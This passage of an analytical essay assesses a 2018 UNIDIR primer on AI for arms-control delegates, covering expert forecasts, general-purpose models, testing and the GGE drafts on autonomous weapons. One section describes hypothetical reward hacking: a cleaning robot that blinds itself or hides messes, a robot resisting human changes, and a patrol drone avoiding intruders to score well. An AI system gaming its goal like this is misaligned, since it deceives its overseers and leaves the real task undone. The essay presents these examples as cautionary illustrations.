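The same goes for UNIDIR's remark that AlphaGo "reportedly" plays poorly on a board of a different size. Its source is an answer on Quora, a public question-and-answer website. A paper UNIDIR already cited would have been a better source. Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero choose among 362 moves in Go, one for each point on a 19 × 19 board plus a pass. A 20 × 20 board has 401 possible moves, so the networks have no output for 39 of them. These two programs couldn't play properly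 on the larger board without changes because of how they were designed, not because of forgetting.

UNIDIR also wrote that AI systems generally can't transfer skills from one task to a related one, which was too strong even in 2018. For their bird experiments, Kemker and colleagues reused features learned by a network that others had trained on ImageNet, and they called this common practice. In a footnote on recent progress, UNIDIR itself cites a Google system that could translate between two languages without having seen examples of that pair.

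### General-purpose models in 2026

The claim that all AI is narrow is now out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a single model that fills in online forms, does research, analyses scientific data, creates websites and troubleshoots software. The model also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system explores and solves unfamiliar environments. In a statement published by OpenAI, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said that it beat the foundation's human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models also went from struggling with the complicated strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty in six months.

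AI became general without researchers solving the problem of forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it trains on new ones. Developers mostly avoid the problem by training one very large network on a mixture of many subjects and tasks. The trained model can then pick up a new game within a session by using what it has just seen, without changing its weights and overwriting what it learned before.

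A generally capable model can still be unreliable, though. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models real tasks from their own workplace, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The leading models averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test with newer models. None met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The test covers few tasks and only one employer, but it suggests that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short on real work.

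Hong and colleagues say one reason for the gap is that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade. As with Go, a clear goal still makes a problem easier for AI, though AI no longer strictly needs one.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He finds that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, and that these gaps have become harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. That makes it harder to follow UNIDIR's warning that people must know where to use AI systems and what their limits are. AlphaZero's limits were obvious because the copy trained on chess could only play chess, whereas a general-purpose model will attempt almost any task, including ones it does badly.

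## Expert surveys, systems in use and the risks of AI in war

UNIDIR turned to surveys to estimate when AI would match people at everything, because no experiment could determine this. It reported that researchers saw a 50% chance of human-level AI within the next 45 years, and that several recent surveys placed its arrival around the 2040s.

### The survey behind the 45 years

The 45-year figure comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 responded in May and June 2016. The 45 years therefore end in 2061, although a delegate who read "the next 45 years" in 2018 would have counted to 2063.

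The survey asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which requires much more than matching people. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), another of UNIDIR's sources, Müller and Bostrom had asked experts in 2012 and 2013 about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. UNIDIR called both "human-level AI", so part of the gap between the 2040s and 2061 may come from the wording of the questions.

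Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% after 45 years. Averaging can hide disagreement. If half the respondents were sure that the machines would arrive by 2040 and the other half that they wouldn't arrive before 2100, the average would be 50% for all the years in between, although no respondent thought the probability was 50%.

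The actual answers differed a lot. As a group, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task within 30 years, while for the North Americans the forecast reached 50% only after 74 years. Forecasts also differed depending on whether respondents gave a year for a fixed probability or a probability for a fixed year, even though the two versions of the question are logically equivalent. A separate group estimated that it would take 122 years for machines to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. A machine that beats people at every task should also beat them at every occupation, so it's hard to see how both forecasts could be right.

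UNIDIR advised treating such predictions with "a healthy amount of scepticism" but left out the 122-year estimate, which would have been the best argument for that advice.

The survey is good evidence of what machine-learning researchers believed in 2016, because those who didn't respond were similar to those who did in seniority, citations, gender and country. But the respondents may not have been able to predict the future. Grace and colleagues cite research in which political experts predicted worse than crude extrapolation. Depending on where they had studied, the respondents also expected truck driving to become automatable within 10 to 13 years, but their own job, AI research, only after 80 to 124 years.

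Grace and others put the same question to a larger group of researchers in 2023. They reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that the 50% date had moved to 2047, from 2060 in their survey a year earlier.

### Superintelligence

UNIDIR quoted warnings about superintelligence from Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, but saw no near-term danger "given the limitations of AI systems today". It said the danger might arise if a machine as good as people at building AI built a slightly better machine, which could then build a better one still. UNIDIR compared this to the way programs had surpassed people at Go by playing against themselves. The comparison is loose, because AlphaZero, one of those programs, got better at a game with fixed rules and never redesigned its own learning method.

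Experts disagreed about how quickly AI would advance to superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom found that experts expected it less than 30 years after machines reached a high level of general ability. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of that point.

UNIDIR was reassured mainly because AI was narrow and couldn't transfer skills. Neither is true of the general-purpose models of 2026, though they still fall short of UNIDIR's definition of superintelligence, which requires vastly exceeding people in every domain. UNIDIR was therefore right about the eight years after it wrote, but those reasons no longer apply to the years ahead.

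UNIDIR's scepticism about forecasts of superintelligence gave delegates no good reason to assume it would probably arrive later, because an unreliable forecast can be too late as well as too early. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' 50% date moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047, although this shift doesn't show when superintelligence will arrive.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which UNIDIR recommended to delegates, Amodei, Olah and colleagues studied accidents with ordinary machine learning. They set aside extreme scenarios about superintelligence because these could lead to needlessly speculative discussion, and they expected accident problems to matter more as AI systems took on more important tasks. UNIDIR's definition requires a system to outperform people in every domain, which is too strict a test for when to worry, because a system could do great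 harm without meeting it.

### Driverless cars and doctors

UNIDIR was more concrete about systems already in use. In 2018, even cars with the most advanced autopilots needed a human to do some of the driving. UNIDIR expected that cars would eventually drive themselves in a wide variety of environments, while people would still make higher-level decisions such as where to go. It thought AI was unlikely to replace doctors entirely, because explaining a diagnosis and weighing up treatments require empathy and an understanding of context.

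Driverless taxis have since become an ordinary service in some cities, with passengers choosing only the destination. UNIDIR expected people and cars to divide the work this way, although the taxis don't yet operate in a wide variety of environments.

UNIDIR also pointed out that even a self-driving car that works perfectly raises questions its makers can't settle by testing, such as whether it may break the speed limit when keeping up with faster traffic would be safer. Human drivers decide this themselves, often without thinking, but someone has to set a rule for a self-driving car.

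The prediction about doctors is harder to test, because UNIDIR only doubted that AI would replace them entirely. The prediction would still hold even if software took over diagnosis and routine prescriptions, as long as some doctors remained.

A program that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor also has less room to do harm than a machine that acts on its own. Amodei and colleagues similarly distinguish systems that only make recommendations from systems that directly control something, such as an industrial process, and can cause harm that people can't necessarily correct. An autonomous weapon is an extreme case of direct control, since nobody can undo a death.

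### Four weaknesses and a wrong goal

UNIDIR warned that many advanced methods have problems with "predictability, explainability, verifiability, and reliability", but didn't define these terms, which are easy to confuse.

The reliability of a program that looks for tanks in aerial photographs is how consistently it gets the answer right, say in 99 out of 100. Its predictability is whether people can tell in advance what it will do with a particular photograph. The program could be reliable and still unpredictable if nobody knows which photograph it will get wrong. Its explainability is whether people can find out why it mistook a bus for a tank, which is hard with a neural network.

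Verifiability is whether people can establish that the program meets its requirements before they use it. Testing can do this only up to a point. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is:

chance of a perfect record = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails 1% of the time, the chance that it gets through 300 trials without a failure is about 5%. So an army that has seen 300 successes in a row can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is much lower. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.01%, the army would need about 30,000 successes in a row.

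A system can also work exactly as built and still do harm if its designers gave it the wrong goal. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office cleaning robot whose designers reward it for an environment free of messes. The robot could earn the reward by cleaning, but also by disabling its vision so that it doesn't find any messes, or by covering them with something it can't see through.

Adding more rules doesn't easily solve the problem. If designers reward a robot only for moving a box across a room, it may knock over a vase on the way. They can penalize it for breaking the vase, but the room contains many other things to break. They might then penalize any change to the room, but this would give the robot a reason to stop people from changing it.

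The robot is fictional, so the example illustrates how a goal can go wrong but isn't evidence of how often this happens. The example also applies to military tasks. A patrol drone rewarded for reporting few intruders could score well by flying where it can't see them.

### Testing a system for war

UNIDIR wrote that AI systems are unusually hard to test for war because it is an adversarial environment in which adaptation and surprise are common. The calculation above holds only if the trials resemble the situations in which people will use the system, and an enemy has a strong incentive to create situations that differ from the trials.

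Suppose the tank-finding program finds 99.9% of tanks in testing and misses the rest because of a rare paint pattern. Once the enemy discovers the pattern, it can paint all its tanks that way, and the program may find none of them. The army can have its own staff play the enemy during tests, but they can only try the tricks they think of.

Whether something is a lawful target can also change during a war. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to purely civilian use. A weapon could recognize the bus perfectly and still attack it unlawfully, because the bus is no longer a military target.

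After warning about tragic accidents, UNIDIR remarked that using lethal force, or being prepared to use it, is sometimes necessary to prevent greater harm. This makes a safe failure harder to define, because an air-defence system can cause deaths by firing at an airliner or by not firing at an incoming missile. Making the system less likely to fire reduces the first risk but increases the second. UNIDIR left states to decide how to balance the two.

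### UNIDIR's later work

The primer gives all this about a page. UNIDIR returned to it in a series of longer papers:

- *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018) separated bias that comes from training data from bias that appears when people use a system in a setting it wasn't built for.
- *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2019) explained how data shapes what such systems do.
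- *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), by Arthur Holland Michel, dealt with predictability and understandability. Whether people understand a system depends partly on the people, since an engineer may understand a weapon that its operator doesn't.
- *Known Unknowns* (2021), also by Holland Michel, was about failures that begin with data.

Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) drew on this work in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a report for UNIDIR. They write that military training data may be scarce, incomplete or biased, and that a system may respond unpredictably to a situation its data didn't cover. A drone's software might take a civilian man for a fighter because most of the fighters in its data were men. An intelligence system might treat armed people as a threat where carrying arms is customary. These cases are hypothetical, and the report infers them partly from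 evidence about civilian AI.

The report is more specific than the primer about testing. Armies traditionally test a prototype, then run operational trials, and assume the product will stay the same. An AI system's performance may change with new data, so Persi Paoli and colleagues want evaluation and legal review to continue after deployment. They add that a system tested successfully in a desert may not work as well in snow, which matters when allies share models. They also see possible benefits, such as AI that could combine data on blast radius, population density and timing to advise commanders on whether a strike would be lawful.

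They call explainability an unresolved technical problem. Techniques for explaining an AI system's decisions exist, but applying them to complex military systems remains difficult. They want at least thorough documentation and rules for preserving evidence, so that states can investigate possible violations of the laws of war. Such records could show what a weapon did before it hit a bus, but not necessarily why its software identified the bus as a target.

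### The same concerns in the rolling text

Several of these concerns appear in the GGE's drafts, but delegates may not have got them from the primer. UNIDIR had taken some of them from other people's research, and states, campaigners and the Red Cross have raised them independently. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists four UNIDIR workshops for delegates during the group's last session, but that isn't evidence of who influenced whom.

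The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 prohibits the use of a LAWS if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires. The rule requires a weapon's effects to be predictable, but not its inner workings, so a commander might be able to use an opaque weapon lawfully by restricting it tightly enough. The draft suggests limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The United States objected in September 2026 that the prohibition was unclear and that existing rules already covered it, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

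The December draft also says that states should ensure that a LAWS can't "significantly" modify its mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. A weapon that keeps learning in the field may no longer behave as it did when engineers tested it. On 4 September 2026, hours before the group adopted its final report, Türkiye's delegate said that Türkiye reads the clause as still allowing autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human has authorized, according to the United Nations transcript.

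The same draft calls for testing through "realistic simulations" of how a LAWS would be used in operational environments. The chair explained in September that the group had limited the clause to simulations so that battlegrounds wouldn't become testing grounds. He also thought it unclear what made a simulation realistic. Australia wanted to keep the word because realistic simulations give users confidence in a system, according to a United Nations transcript. Both positions have merit, since a simulation is safer than a battlefield but includes only the unexpected events that its programmers put in.

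Under two further clauses, states should prevent and mitigate bias "as much as possible". One covers unintended bias, including in data sets, and the other covers automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too readily, which can make human supervision much less effective than it seems. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, argued for negotiating this text into a legally binding instrument.

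The December draft doesn't list the four weaknesses, but by July 2026 the group's draft report required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which the ICRC welcomed. Traceability, which replaced verifiability on the list, means being able to reconstruct afterwards what a system did. Pakistan's delegate gave the clearest argument for all four in the United Nations transcript, saying that people can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if its behaviour is predictable and reliable, and can investigate an attack and hold someone accountable only if the system is traceable and explainable. Russia responded to the same proposal by saying that nobody had made clear what the concepts meant or how states would apply them, and offered to work on definitions.

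The revised draft of 3 September kept "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable" but dropped "explainable". Chile and Stop Killer Robots objected, according to that day's United Nations transcript. An observer from Nottingham University proposed definitions for all four terms, which would have answered part of Russia's complaint, but the group had one day left. According to the United Nations transcript, when the chair presented the adopted report the following week, he said its risk-reduction measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS. This requirement is easier to meet than explainability, since people can learn what a weapon tends to do without knowing why.
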